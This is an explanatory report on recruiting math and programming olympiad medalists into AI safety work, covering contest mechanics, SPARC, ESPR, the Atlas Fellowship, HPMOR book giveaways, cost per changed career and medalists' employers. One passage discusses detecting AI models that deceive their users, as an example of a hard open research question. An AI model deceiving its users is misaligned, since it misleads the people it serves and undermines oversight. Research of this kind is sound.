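# Recruiting math and programming olympiad medalists into AI safety research

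## What an olympiad medal measures, and why AI safety groups look for medalists

An olympiad is an international contest in one subject for school students, who are selected in their own countries. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) dates from 1959 and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest, from 1989. Since about 2012, people who worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have sought out teenagers who do well in these contests. They have run summer camps for them, paid for scholarships and given away books. They hope some will take up alignment research, work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. AI companies and trading firms want the same people, and the AI companies also need staff for capabilities research, work on making AI systems able to do more.

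Whether it makes sense to recruit medalists depends partly on what a medal indicates about a student, which depends on how the contests work.

### The two contests

Every IMO contestant has passed through a national selection process. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) describes how the United States chooses its team. Students in the top percentiles of the American Mathematics Competitions take a harder exam, the 500 best scorers on that exam enter the USA Mathematical Olympiad, and further tests and training camps reduce them to a team of six. In Brazil, about 18 million students take part in the national olympiad for public schools. Each country may send at most six contestants, whatever its population, so the seventh-best student in a large, strong country stays home while weaker students from elsewhere compete. The 2026 contest in Shanghai drew 666 contestants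 from 117 countries, both records according to *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (Mathematical Association of America, 2026).

On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems, using only pens, rulers and compasses. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, participating countries propose the problems and must supply solutions. A jury of team leaders then picks six problems and approves a marking scheme for each before the contest. Afterwards, a country's own leaders and a group of markers from the host country independently assess each of its contestants' solutions, then agree on a whole number of points from 0 to 7. Contestants earn these points for proofs. A correct number without a proof gets at most one point, according to a 2025 essay on the contest by the research group Epoch AI.

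Attempts at a problem tend to earn full marks or almost none. *IMO 2026 results* (British Mathematical Olympiad, 2026) shows that 34 of the British team's 36 marks were 0, 1 or the full 7. One member won gold with 29 points, from four complete solutions and one point on another problem. Three others scored 22, one point short of silver.

A medal reflects how a contestant ranked that year rather than a fixed level of skill. The IMO's regulations cap medals at half the field unless two thirds of the jury vote for more, and set a ratio of gold to silver to bronze of roughly 1:2:3. In practice, about 8 percent of contestants win gold, 16 percent silver and 24 percent bronze. The score needed for each medal varies considerably from year to year. The IMO's *Results* put the gold cutoff at 35 points in 2025 and 24 in 2021, so a contestant with 28 points won silver in 2025 but would have won gold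 in 2021.

The jury also has some discretion, which Joseph Myers (2026) traces in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices*. Half of the 2026 field was 333 students, but 36 students had tied on 16 points, so the jury could give either 313 medals or 349. It voted for 349, which gave all 36 a medal.

Each country sends up to four contestants to the IOI, and the IOI's *Regulations* (2024) require countries to choose them by testing programming and problem solving. On each of two days, contestants have five hours to work on three tasks. They submit C++ programs to a grading system, which runs each program on prepared test cases under time and memory limits. According to the IOI rules for 2026, a task is worth 100 points, divided among subtasks, and a program's score on a subtask is normally its score on the worst test case. A program that fails a single case can therefore earn nothing for that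 subtask. Contestants see their scores during the contest and may submit up to 50 times per task. Ties aside, one twelfth of contestants win gold, one sixth silver and one quarter bronze.

### A problem with an answer

The first problem of the first IMO, in 1959, has a short solution. The task was to prove that for every positive whole number n, the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is in its lowest terms.

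A contestant might start with small cases. For n = 1 the fraction is 25/17, for n = 2 it is 46/31, for n = 3 it is 67/45, and none of these reduces. But infinitely many cases remain however many one tries, so the examples prove nothing. The useful move is to ask what a common factor would have to look like. Suppose a whole number d divides both 21n + 4 and 14n + 3. Then d also divides any multiple of either, and the difference between two such multiples. The contestant can choose the multiples freely, and chooses the ones that make n disappear:

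3(14n + 3) − 2(21n + 4) = (42n + 9) − (42n + 8) = 1.

So d divides 1 and must be 1. The top and bottom of the fraction therefore have no larger common factor for any n, which completes the proof.

Present-day problems are much harder. Each day usually has an easy problem, a medium one and a hard one. According to Epoch AI's essay, the hard ones add abstraction, many steps, and the need to come up with something new. Some of them give professional mathematicians trouble. Present-day problems still have much in common with the fraction, though. Somebody else has chosen the question and stated it exactly. The contestant knows that a proof exists, that it needs no university mathematics, and that a very good student can find it in a morning. This helps, because an approach that seems to need a graduate textbook is probably the wrong one. A marker who has never met the contestant can then check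 the proof line by line.

Contest skill, then, is the ability to solve well-posed problems, which have known solutions, within hours.

### A problem without one

Researchers use "research taste" to mean something different. Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, described it in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) as roughly the ability to choose good problems. Neel Nanda, who works in the same area with AI safety in mind, defines it more broadly in the sequence of posts that opens with *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025). His definition covers every open-ended decision in a project, including which problem to take up, which odd results to chase or ignore, and which experiment would separate two explanations. He thinks people mostly learn taste, but slowly, because the feedback is slow. An experiment may give a result within hours or days, but it can take months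 to find out whether the idea behind it was good. In this report, research taste means judgment about which problems matter, which approaches are promising and which results to believe.

One question in alignment research is how to tell when an AI model is deceiving its users. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives it as an example of a safety question on which nobody can score progress against a verifiable answer. A model that makes a false statement may simply be mistaken. To call it deceptive, a researcher has to attribute to it a belief that the statement is false and an intention to mislead, and both are hard to establish. The researcher might instead deliberately train a model to lie and build a detector that catches it, but that detector might not catch a model that had come to deceive people without such training. Somebody has to judge whether the artificial case is close enough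 to the real one to justify half a year of work. Unlike an olympiad problem, the question has no marking scheme approved by a jury, and nobody knows whether it has a solution as worded.

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, David Demitri Africa (2026) regards the early work of turning a vague worry into a precise question as a main bottleneck in the field, along with deciding which directions matter. At an olympiad, the problem committee does that early work before the contest begins.

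Experienced people also disagree about what good work looks like. Baig and colleagues recruited ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, to score 135 research proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal. One researcher's preference between two proposals matched the others' 53 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. After the researchers discussed their differences in pairs and revised their scores, agreement rose to 68 percent among the judgments in which they reported strong confidence. It reached 77 percent in a final set of pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart.

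In 17 percent of the disagreements, one of the two researchers had misread the text. More often they differed over how well a technique would work or how future AI systems would behave (23 percent), or over how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty (21 percent). An AI model wrote all the proposals, which may have been closer in quality than proposals written by people, and that would lower agreement. The experiment suggests that experienced researchers share enough taste to tell a clearly better proposal from a clearly worse one, but that they agree much less than two markers using an IMO marking scheme.

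### How the recruiting began

The Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put the idea of looking for olympiad medalists in writing in 2012. Its staff expected machines to eventually far exceed human intelligence, and wanted to work out beforehand how to build a "Friendly AI" that would be safe for humanity. They saw this largely as a theoretical problem. *So You Want to Save the World*, an essay that recommends donating to the institute, says that "the world must be saved by mathematicians, computer scientists, and philosophers."

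*Building toward a Friendly AI team* lists the qualities the institute wanted in team members. They should be very good at mathematics, "probably at the IMO medal-winning level", because they would have to create a lot of new mathematics. They should also be trustworthy, altruistic, determined, unusually rational and deeply committed to reducing the risk from AI. The institute wanted that commitment because a hedge fund or Google might otherwise hire them away, along with any dangerous knowledge they had gained. It conceded that the number of people on Earth who met every criterion might be close to zero.

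The institute thought mathematical ability was harder to change than the other traits on its list, so it proposed to find people who already had that ability and teach them about AI risk and rationality. It would then focus on the few who became committed, choose the most altruistic, trustworthy and hard-working of them, and try them out for three months.

Readers of the post argued about the olympiad part. "What is with you guys and the math olympiad?" asked one, who had won a medal at an international science olympiad and considered it weak evidence of character. This reader pointed out that many able students never enter, and that a medal may owe a lot to good teachers or keen parents. Two of the reader's former teammates were now studying medicine "to make money". The reader also estimated that the pool was under 500 people a year (the IMO gave 276 medals in 2012) and said companies were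 already trying to recruit them. An IMO gold medalist in the thread had received no recruiting calls or emails in twenty years, while an IOI silver medalist had heard from many companies, mostly in quantitative finance and technology.

The institute's side replied that the post had referred to a medal-winning *level*, which people without medals could also reach. Commenters then discussed whether anything predicted mathematical ability better than the IMO, the Putnam (a contest for North American undergraduates) or a perfect score on the mathematics SAT at an early age. Somebody suggested original research. Another commenter answered that few teenagers get the chance to do any, and that when they do, an adviser has often chosen the problem and guided the student through it, so an outsider can hardly tell whose work it is.

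The fullest defense came from a commenter who had helped select students for SPARC, a new summer camp for mathematically talented teenagers. The commenter granted that contests miss most people of comparable ability and that some medalists fall below the level in question, but thought contest results produce far fewer false positives than almost any other outside sign of ability before people start research careers. Contests also had a community in which the camp's instructors already had credibility.

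One participant guessed that the interest came entirely from Paul Christiano, an IMO silver medalist who was then a research associate of the institute and later became one of the best-known alignment researchers. The answer was, "No, we were IMO fetishists before we met Paul."

### The argument for recruiting medalists

Nobody in that discussion set the case out formally, but one can assemble it from the post and the replies. It has four premises.

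1. A few exceptional researchers matter far more to progress in alignment than a larger number of competent ones.
2. Olympiad results identify exceptional ability early and cheaply.
3. The ability that wins medals carries over to alignment research.
4. An early introduction to the subject changes what medalists do with their careers.

The claim about exceptional researchers explains why the institute was willing to plan around a team for which almost nobody qualified. If one outstanding person can do what fifty good ones cannot, a recruiter should accept a small pool of candidates and a high cost per recruit.

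Olympiad results cost recruiters little because other people pay for the search. National organizations test thousands of students, in some countries millions, and the IMO posts the finalists' names and scores on a public website. A recruiter can start with this list of a few hundred teenagers, years before any of them has a degree or a publication to judge by.

The institute expected skill in contests to carry over to alignment because it thought Friendly AI would need new mathematics, and medalists are good at mathematics.

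The premise about careers answers a reader's 2012 objection that someone whose best achievement is an IMO result needs another five to ten years of study before doing basic research. The reply was that those years are the opportunity to interest the student in rationality and in risks to humanity's survival. A seventeen-year-old has usually not yet settled on a degree, let alone an employer. The premise requires a counterfactual effect, meaning that medalists go on to do something different from what they would have done if nobody had approached them. A program has no such effect on a medalist who would have found alignment research without help, however good the research turns out to be.

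## The camps, scholarships and free books aimed at medalists

### SPARC

Five people founded SPARC, the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition, in 2012, the same year the Singularity Institute described its ideal team. Students attend for free. *Teaching Today's AI Students To Be Tomorrow's Ethical Leaders* (Tucker Davey, 2018) lists the founders as Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Andrew Critch, Anna Salamon and Yan Zhang, all AI researchers or safety advocates. They reasoned that AI is more likely to turn out well if the people building it are thoughtful and broad-minded. Their aim was looser than the institute's. SPARC would count a former student who became a conscientious engineer at Google as a success, whereas the institute worried about losing people to Google.

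In the camp's early years, 30 to 35 students came for two weeks each summer. Most had won mathematics or computing olympiads, and Zhang, the director, thought such students seldom needed more mathematics. He taught classes on social skills, led improvisation games and invited a few talented writers to join the students. In 2016 and 2017 the camp also held more than ten classes on machine learning, AI safety and risks to humanity's survival. Christiano taught one called "Effective Do-Gooding", and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, taught optimization. Instructors discussed effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited resources, but Zhang told Davey, "We don't push the students to become EA."

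The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, recommended a grant of $88,050 for the camp. The proposal, which Kumar (2016) reproduces in *AI Researcher Jacob Steinhardt*, gives IMO competitors as its example of the students the camp wanted. The planned teaching included how to choose a career that does a lot of good, with "AI safety research as a primary consideration". Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, later renewed its support with $560,000 over two years. It was especially interested in the possibility that students would learn about effective altruism and the issues that matter to effective altruists.

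Evan Chen attended SPARC in 2013 and 2014 and returned as a counselor in 2015. In *Things SPARC*, he guesses that he picked up about a quarter of his everyday life skills there. He learned to drop activities that added little to his life, to use probabilities in ordinary decisions, and to guard his time. He also became more willing to take unusual paths, such as more or less dropping out of high school to train for the IMO. He thinks people underrate the value of the friends they make at the camp, who keep encouraging one another to think this way. His list does not include AI. In 2018 he added a warning that the description now seemed much less accurate, because both he and the camp had changed.

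SPARC has run every year since 2012. On Manifund, a website where projects seek donations, its organizers describe the 2026 camp as a ten-day program for about 30 students, three of whom had attended the IMO. The AI safety teachers have worked at MATS and BlueDot, which train newcomers to the field. A former trader teaches a class on markets, and other classes cover topology, type theory and statistics. Guest speakers come from Anthropic, Stripe and the hedge fund Citadel, among others. The camp costs $100,000 to $150,000 a year, and trading firms, which also hire medalists, have provided $120,000. The organizers are looking for other donors because they do not want those firms to be the only sponsors.

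### ESPR and its sister camps

A European offshoot, EuroSPARC, began in 2016 and became the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR) the following year. In 2018 Davey described ESPR as "explicitly focused on AI risk", but its *FAQ* now lists sessions on information theory, cryptography, communication, game theory and judgment under uncertainty as well as AI. According to the EA Forum's *European Summer Program on Rationality* entry, past participants include IMO gold medalists, and Open Philanthropy had given the program $510,000 by July 2022. Its current funder is Carina Initiatives.

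FABRIC, a nonprofit in Prague, runs ESPR and several other camps in Europe and Asia. In 2026 ESPR offered about 30 students aged 16 to 19 free tuition, food and lodging for ten days in July and August at a country house in Somerset, England. Later in August, FABRIC held its third Program on AI and Reasoning (PAIR) in the same county for students aged 16 to 21. *Apply to ESPR and PAIR 2026* describes PAIR's subject as how current AI systems work, mathematical theories of the human mind, and how the two relate.

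### The Atlas Fellowship

The Atlas Fellowship, which started in 2022, was a much more expensive attempt to reach talented teenagers. Its staff looked for intellectual ability, initiative, curiosity and a willingness to change one's mind. Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023) and the application advice published alongside it list olympiad medals as one sign of ability, along with original research, ambitious projects and high test scores. Applicants without any of these could still show their ability on the application's puzzles.

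In 2022 Atlas ran five 11-day programs for 111 fellows from 18 countries, each of whom could receive a $50,000 scholarship. The scholarship had fallen to $10,000 by the second year, according to *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*. Students could choose classes on climate change, poverty, game theory and the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can.

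Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had each given the Atlas Fellowship $5 million by July 2022, according to the fellowship's entry on the EA Forum. Open Philanthropy later gave another $1.8 million, which it classed as spending on the community of people who work to reduce global catastrophic risks.

The cost drew criticism, and one critic put it at about $85,000 per fellow. Atlas argued that talented teenagers waste their best years trying to impress university admissions officers, and that money would free them to work on something important. Atlas also offered $500 to anyone who nominated a student it later accepted. A reader of the announcement worried that this would lead people to praise mediocre candidates, and staff replied that nominations only spread the word and did not affect admission.

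That reply deals with favoritism, but nominations still affect who hears about a program. News that spreads through olympiad circles mostly reaches students with good teachers and well-connected friends, who are also the most likely to discover AI safety on their own. Atlas did invite applicants from "nontraditional" backgrounds, and its puzzles gave them a way in if they knew the program existed.

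In November 2023 one of the co-founders announced there would be no more programs and gave three reasons. He had hoped to expand to hundreds of students a year, but funding on that scale now looked unlikely. (The Future Fund had collapsed along with FTX a year earlier.) The program had helped its fellows take on ambitious projects, but less than he had hoped. And because AI was advancing so fast, he and other staff thought they could do more good by working on AI safety themselves.

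### Books for winners

Books cost far less than camps. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) is a free online novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, in which Harry investigates magic as a scientist would. In 2019 Mikhail Yagudin asked for $28,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for projects meant to improve humanity's long-run prospects. He wanted to give printed copies to contestants at the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and the 2020 IMO, planned for Saint Petersburg. The organizers had agreed to hand the books out as prizes to about 650 people.

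Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, explained in April 2019 that he supported the idea partly because many of the people he most respected in the field had come to it through HPMOR (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). He thought the book taught readers to form hypotheses, test them and drop the ones that failed. He also thought that olympiads select strongly for intelligence and weakly for conscientiousness and creativity, and that contestants are young enough that a book might change their plans.

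The argument from respected colleagues is weaker than it looks, because Habryka could see the readers who had gone on to work in the field but didn't estimate how many readers had done nothing differently. By his own account, hundreds of thousands of people had read the book. Some of those colleagues might also have found the field without it.

He was least sure of the team. He did not know Yagudin and had no strong recommendation for him, but was reassured because he believed Yagudin was coordinating with the group behind a successful Russian printing of HPMOR. Mikhail Samin, who led that printing, later said the group had not coordinated with Yagudin.

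A critic wrote that the proposal "feels right but lacks evidence and careful analysis", and that other books would introduce effective altruism more directly. Defenders answered that nobody should try to persuade IMO contestants to join a movement. They preferred HPMOR because it was mainly about how to think, and because some of the olympiad organizers had read and liked it. The Centre for Effective Altruism had to approve the fund's grants, but before it decided, a private donor covered the cost instead.

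Samin's own distribution was separate and larger. In *I have thousands of copies of HPMOR in Russian*, he explains that a crowdfunding campaign had paid for 21,000 copies, and 11,000 of them went to the backers. In December 2022 he began offering the rest to winners of international and Russian olympiads. About 250 of the first 400 recipients also asked for *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book on the dangers of advanced AI.

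By January 2025, some 1,500 olympiad winners had received HPMOR, including more than 60 IMO and IOI medalists, and Samin had their contact details. Samin (2025) reports in *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners* that the only follow-up was an email telling some of those still at school about Atlas, and that "a couple of them became fellows". Neither he nor the other Russian-speaking effective altruists he knew had time to do more. He asked for a volunteer who understood AI risk to go through the medalists one by one and offer the promising ones a call.

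Readers of the post disagreed about whether medalists were the right audience. One IMO medalist saw no value in sending the novel to potential researchers. Another had read it ten years earlier, had gone into AI safety partly because of it, and thought the plan was sensible. A third reader suggested looking beyond the winners of the national olympiad, because able students from remote places were more likely to enter the Tournament of Towns, which was easier to reach. Samin thought organizers paid for regional winners to travel to the national final, but he was already giving books to participants in the tournament's summer conference.

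### Recruiting teenagers to a cause

A harsher reply to Samin's post said, "This screams 'cult tactic' to me," and asked whether effective altruists were supposed to find important projects or "high-value targets" for their own community. Samin answered that he wanted capable people to learn about what was probably the most important problem humanity had ever faced, and to be able to work on it if they chose to. But he had also written that it would be valuable to "alignment-pill these people", and he preferred giving books to students rather than school libraries partly because "then we get to have their contact details".

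"Cult" seems the wrong word for the mailing. The students had asked for the books, read them at home or not at all, and in most cases never heard from anyone again. The worry applies better to camps, where a sixteen-year-old spends ten days away from home among admired adults who share an outlook, and leaves with a group of friends who share it too. Chen valued this about SPARC, but it could also make it hard for a teenager to disagree.

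In his grant write-up, Habryka reasonably proposed that people who try to change the course of a minor's life should respect the minor's autonomy and avoid social pressure that the minor may not yet have learned to handle. For the book prizes, he relied on the olympiads' experience of looking after children, but a camp has to protect its students itself. ESPR's staff meet minors at the airport, and some staff are trained in first aid and crisis intervention. These measures keep students safe but do little for their independence of mind. SPARC addressed this in 2018 through Zhang's policy of exposing students to ideas without pushing them.

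That policy is in some tension with donors' motives, because donors who care about AI safety would be wasting their money if a camp never changed anyone's plans. Hoping to change students' plans doesn't make the camps manipulative, just as a chemistry teacher may hope that some of the class become chemists. But students and parents should be able to find out what the adults hope for, and the programs have differed in how clear they made it. Atlas named Open Philanthropy as its funder and listed risks from advanced AI among the problems it wanted fellows to consider. SPARC, Chen wrote, looked on paper like a mathematics or computer science camp, while its grant proposal put careers in AI safety near the center.

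### What a changed career costs

SPARC spends about $4,200 per student, based on the midpoint of its budget range. The critic's figure of $85,000 per Atlas fellow is plausible for 2022, since a full scholarship alone was $50,000. Atlas had received $10 million by July of that year, or about $90,000 for each of its 111 fellows, though it may not have spent all of the money on them.

Donors want to know the cost of each career that changes because of a program. None of these programs appears to have published a measurement of how many careers it changes, so any calculation has to assume a rate. The middle column below assumes one participant in 30, or one student per SPARC camp.

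| Program | 1 in 10 changes career | 1 in 30 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | $42,000 | $125,000 | $417,000 |
| Atlas, 2022 | $850,000 | $2.55 million | $8.5 million |

The true rate could lie outside this range, and it could differ between the programs. But if SPARC changes one career in 30, Atlas would have had to change the careers of about two thirds of its fellows to match SPARC's cost per career changed. SPARC may have cost more per student in earlier years. If the organizers spent all of Open Philanthropy's $560,000 on two camps of 30 to 35 students, each place cost $8,000 to $9,300, about twice the present cost. Even then, Atlas would have cost around ten times as much per student.

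The 2019 book proposal came to $43 per recipient. If SPARC changes the career of one participant in 30, the $28,000 proposal would have needed a 22 percent chance of changing one career among its 650 contestants to do as well per dollar. This low threshold is a better argument for the books than anything Habryka could show about their effects, but it isn't evidence that the books met it. A career change also doesn't count if the contestant would have read the novel online anyway.

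The programs could easily measure their effects. In 2023 Atlas planned to choose up to 100 fellows and up to 100 finalists, who would get $1,000 and a book but no place at the camp. The weakest fellows and the strongest finalists would have looked much alike when they applied, so a difference in their careers five years later would be mostly due to Atlas. SPARC and ESPR could make the same comparison using the applicants they narrowly rejected. Nobody has done this yet, so the evidence consists of individual recollections and the Atlas co-founder's judgment that the program had achieved less than he hoped.

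### The years between camp and research

A seventeen-year-old who attended a camp in the summer of 2026 will probably finish a first degree in 2030 or 2031. If they then do a doctorate, they would begin independent research between 2034 and 2037. Some people start sooner, but even a student who goes straight from a first degree into an alignment job is unlikely to contribute much before 2031.

Some people building advanced AI expect it before then. *The Free Press Journal* reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. In November, according to Digg, his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of a "minimal" form of AGI before 2028 at 65 percent.

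If Legg is right and a recruit who arrives after AGI is too late to help, each career change that comes in time would cost at least $357,000, up from $125,000. The cost would probably be higher still, because AGI could also arrive between 2028 and 2031. Someone who expects alignment research to need people long after the first AGI would discount later recruits much less. Such forecasts may also prove wrong, and a field that had stopped recruiting teenagers would then lack those recruits in the 2030s.

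The delay has mattered less for earlier cohorts. Someone who attended the first SPARC at seventeen is now about 31 and has had time for a doctorate and several years of research. Most of FABRIC's nearly 400 alumni are still at university or younger. The winners on Samin's list fall in between. A student who was seventeen when Samin began sending out books in December 2022 is now 21, and others had left school before they got theirs. They are adults who asked for a book, and some could start work in alignment within a year or two. Contacting the 60 or so medalists among them, as Samin suggested, would require little more than a researcher's time and would raise fewer worries about influencing minors than another camp for seventeen-year-olds.

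## What medalists go on to do, and which AI companies hire them

Agarwal and colleagues found that olympiad medalists win major science prizes far more often than graduates of the best universities do. They listed all 37,244 people who took part in the five oldest science olympiads (mathematics, physics, chemistry, informatics and biology) between 1959 and 2022. They looked for those names among the 2,125 people who won any of 126 leading prizes, such as the Nobel Prizes and the Turing Award, between 2010 and 2023.

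One in 56 IMO gold medalists had won a prize on the list. Caltech had the highest rate among the universities compared, at one in 862 graduates. The table shows how many times more likely medalists were to win than graduates of ten leading universities combined.

| | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO (mathematics) | 70 | 24 | 9 |
| IOI (informatics) | 17 | 4 | 6 |

The informatics figures are based on only ten prizes, which is probably why bronze medalists seem to do better than silver medalists. IMO contestants won about 88 prizes, all but 11 of them in mathematics, and biology contestants won none.

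Science prizes may also be a poor measure of what programmers achieve. Agarwal and colleagues traced the 100 top scorers from each of the five olympiads in 2000 and found that 58 percent had earned doctorates, with 65 percent in mathematics and 46 percent in informatics. People who skip a doctorate to write software or start a company rarely win science prizes. Three members of OpenAI's founding team, Greg Brockman, Wojciech Zaremba and John Schulman, had taken part in olympiads.

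### Enrichment and coverage

Enrichment and coverage both measure how well a contest picks out future successes. Enrichment is a selected group's success rate divided by a comparison group's. For IMO gold medalists against Caltech graduates, it is 862/56, or about 15. Coverage is the share of all successes that came from the selected group. Olympiad contestants won 107 of the 2,124 prizes that Agarwal and colleagues counted, so coverage was 5 percent.

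At these rates, a foundation that wanted to support ten future prizewinners while they were young would have had to support about 560 IMO gold medalists or 8,620 Caltech students. But if it had supported only olympiad contestants, it would have missed about 95 of every 100 people who went on to win.

The two results are consistent because medalists are so rare. A group's coverage (its share of all successes) equals its enrichment (its success rate relative to the population average) multiplied by its share of the population. A group that makes up one in a thousand people and succeeds 15 times as often as average supplies only 1.5 percent of the successes.

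The enrichment factor of 15 is probably a little high, because the university count includes students who enrolled as late as 2009, while the olympiad count stops with the contestants of 2003, who have had longer to win something. Leaving out the younger students would lower the factor to about 12 if none of them have won anything yet and class sizes stayed the same.

The coverage figure is an even larger underestimate for today's olympiads, because many of today's prizewinners had no olympiad to enter. A scientist who won a prize in 2015 at age 60 was 17 in 1972, before the IOI existed. The United States first entered the IMO in 1974, and China in 1985. In 1985 all the olympiads together drew about 345 contestants from 38 countries, compared with 1,800 in 2022.

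In a 2025 revision, Agarwal and colleagues put medalists' share of the most prestigious prizes at 10 percent. Their share is much higher for the Fields Medal, the best-known award in mathematics, which goes only to people aged 40 or under. Agarwal and Gaulé (2018) report in *Invisible Geniuses* that former IMO medalists won 14 of the 26 Fields Medals awarded between 1994 and 2018, and that 12 of those 14 had won IMO gold. Because of the age limit, most of these winners grew up when the IMO was already large, though the limit may also favor people who excel early.

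Enrichment matters most to a recruiter when approaching each candidate is expensive, such as when it means offering a place at a camp. Coverage matters more when deciding how much a field should rely on contests for recruitment. In the United States, at least, strong students are easy to find one step below the international team. *Young Math Talents in the U.S.* (Lyu, 2025) found that nearly half of the award winners at the national olympiad earned doctorates in mathematics or a related field.

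### Scores, medals and later research

Because prizes are rare, Agarwal and Gaulé also counted the papers and citations of all 4,710 people who competed at the IMO between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point on the 42-point exam was associated with 2.6 percent more mathematics papers and 4.5 percent more citations. A ten-point difference corresponds to roughly 30 percent more papers and more than 50 percent more citations. Points on the hardest problems were stronger predictors than points on the easier ones. The pattern held even among people who competed in the same year and later earned doctorates at the same university.

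Even so, the score alone explained only about 8 percent of the variation in who earned a mathematics doctorate and how much they published. This is partly because everyone at the IMO is already very good, so there are smaller differences in ability for a score to measure. But a recruiter choosing between a gold and a silver medalist can expect medal color to be a weak predictor of which one will do better research.

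The medal itself seems to have little effect on later careers, though it could help a contestant get into a better university or convince a teenager to become a mathematician. Agarwal and Gaulé tested this by comparing contestants just above and just below the medal cutoffs, whose performances were almost the same. In 2000, for example, a contestant with 30 points won gold and one with 29 won silver. The estimated effects of clearing a cutoff on doctorates, papers and citations were close to zero, though imprecise. Among gold medalists, those with higher scores went on to publish more, which the medal can't explain because they all had the same one.

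Agarwal and Gaulé conclude that the IMO reveals differences in talent, by which they mean problem-solving ability from any source, including practice. Their test can't show whether olympiad training helps people become researchers, because contestants on both sides of a medal cutoff had trained, traveled and made friends in the same way.

Opportunity matters too. Contestants from low-income countries published 35 percent fewer mathematics papers than contestants from rich countries with the same score. They were also 16 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics doctorate, as large a gap as that associated with 15 IMO points. Almost all of this gap came from doctorates earned in contestants' home countries. Contestants from poorer countries did not make up for weak universities at home by going abroad more often, and the medalists among them more often had no career that could be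 found online.

*Career paths of the International Mathematics Olympiad (IMO) medalists* (2024) partly contradicts this. It found that medalists' chances of becoming academic mathematicians did not depend on their home country's income, although academics from richer countries performed better. Both studies are consistent with a scholarship making a larger difference to a medalist from Vietnam or Peru than to one already on the way to MIT.

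### Where medalists work

Deedy Das, a partner at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, posted the largest survey of medalists' employers on X in April 2026. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, one of the companies in the data. Das used a web crawler he had built with AI to look for about 18,000 people who had won medals in mathematics, informatics or physics over 25 years, and traced about half of them. The technology writer 听雨 (2026) reports in *IMO/IOI奖牌得主18000人追踪* that, of those who had finished their studies, 36 percent worked in academia, 22 percent in software and technology, and 12 percent in finance. Another 5 percent had founded companies.

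Google employed the most medalists, 212 according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 in *第67届IMO中国队全员金牌 三位上海选手满分登顶* (2026). Jane Street, a trading firm, employed 47, OpenAI 38 and Anthropic 15. If the 212 at Google are the 6 percent that Das reported, he knew the current employer of only about 3,500 people. OpenAI would then employ about 1 percent of them and Anthropic 0.4 percent.

The half of the medalists Das could not trace probably differs from the half he found. Kareem Carr, a researcher quoted by 听雨, pointed out that people with successful careers are easier to trace. Das accepted this but thought it would not change the direction of his results. Academics are also easier to find than traders, because they publish under their own names, so the true share in academia may be below 36 percent. Das had particular trouble with Chinese names, although China has the strongest record at the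 IMO. A user of the Chinese website Zhihu partly filled this gap by tracing 43 members of China's IMO teams from 2006 to 2016. Of these, 39 had gone on to a doctorate and 20 held academic posts, while seven worked at quantitative trading funds and five at technology companies.

Medalists seem to be moving away from academia. The blogger xquant found in *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended Up?* that the share of gold medalists who take a doctorate had fallen by about one percentage point a year for 15 years, and guessed that the reason was better offers from technology and finance. According to 虎嗅网, the share of American team members going into quantitative finance rose from 11 to 29 percent.

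New graduates at Jane Street can earn $400,000 to $700,000 in their first year, and summer interns about $60,000 for ten weeks. Even the largest Atlas Fellowship scholarship was worth less than one of those internships. *The Million-Dollar Talent Wars for 20-Something Math Geniuses* (Amann, 2026) describes trading firms and AI companies bidding for the same few mathematics graduates, with some packages now reaching a million dollars. One recruitment specialist dated the change to the arrival of OpenAI, where the median engineer makes about $555,000.

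Trading firms also reach students early. Jane Street and XTX Markets sponsored the 2025 IMO, according to TBPN Digest's *human teenagers outscored google deepmind and openai at the international math olympiad* (2025), and trading firms have helped pay for SPARC. A nonprofit that wants medalists for alignment research has to compete with these firms. An AI company hiring for the same research can pay much more than a nonprofit, which is one reason a medalist worried about AI may end up working for a company that builds it.

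### What AI companies hire medalists to do

Some medalists lead research. Alexander Wei, who won gold at the IOI, ran the OpenAI project whose model reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO problems. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei and his colleagues Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown say the work took a team of three two months. They used general-purpose reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, rather than a system built only for math. This is capabilities research, and contest medalists have an advantage in it because they know the kind of problems involved.

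Others judge what the models produce. A program can check a final number, but a proof in ordinary prose needs a reader who can find any gaps. According to xquant's later post in the same series, *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended up*, OpenAI had three former IMO medalists grade each of its model's proofs. The post also mentions paid work creating training data, at $65 an hour. Full-time work at that rate would pay about $130,000 a year, a good wage for a student but far less than a trading firm pays.

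Das's company totals do not separate these jobs from alignment research, so it is unclear how many of OpenAI's 38 medalists work on safety. Anyone with the names of the 53 medalists at OpenAI and Anthropic could look up most of their teams, but nobody seems to have published a count by team.

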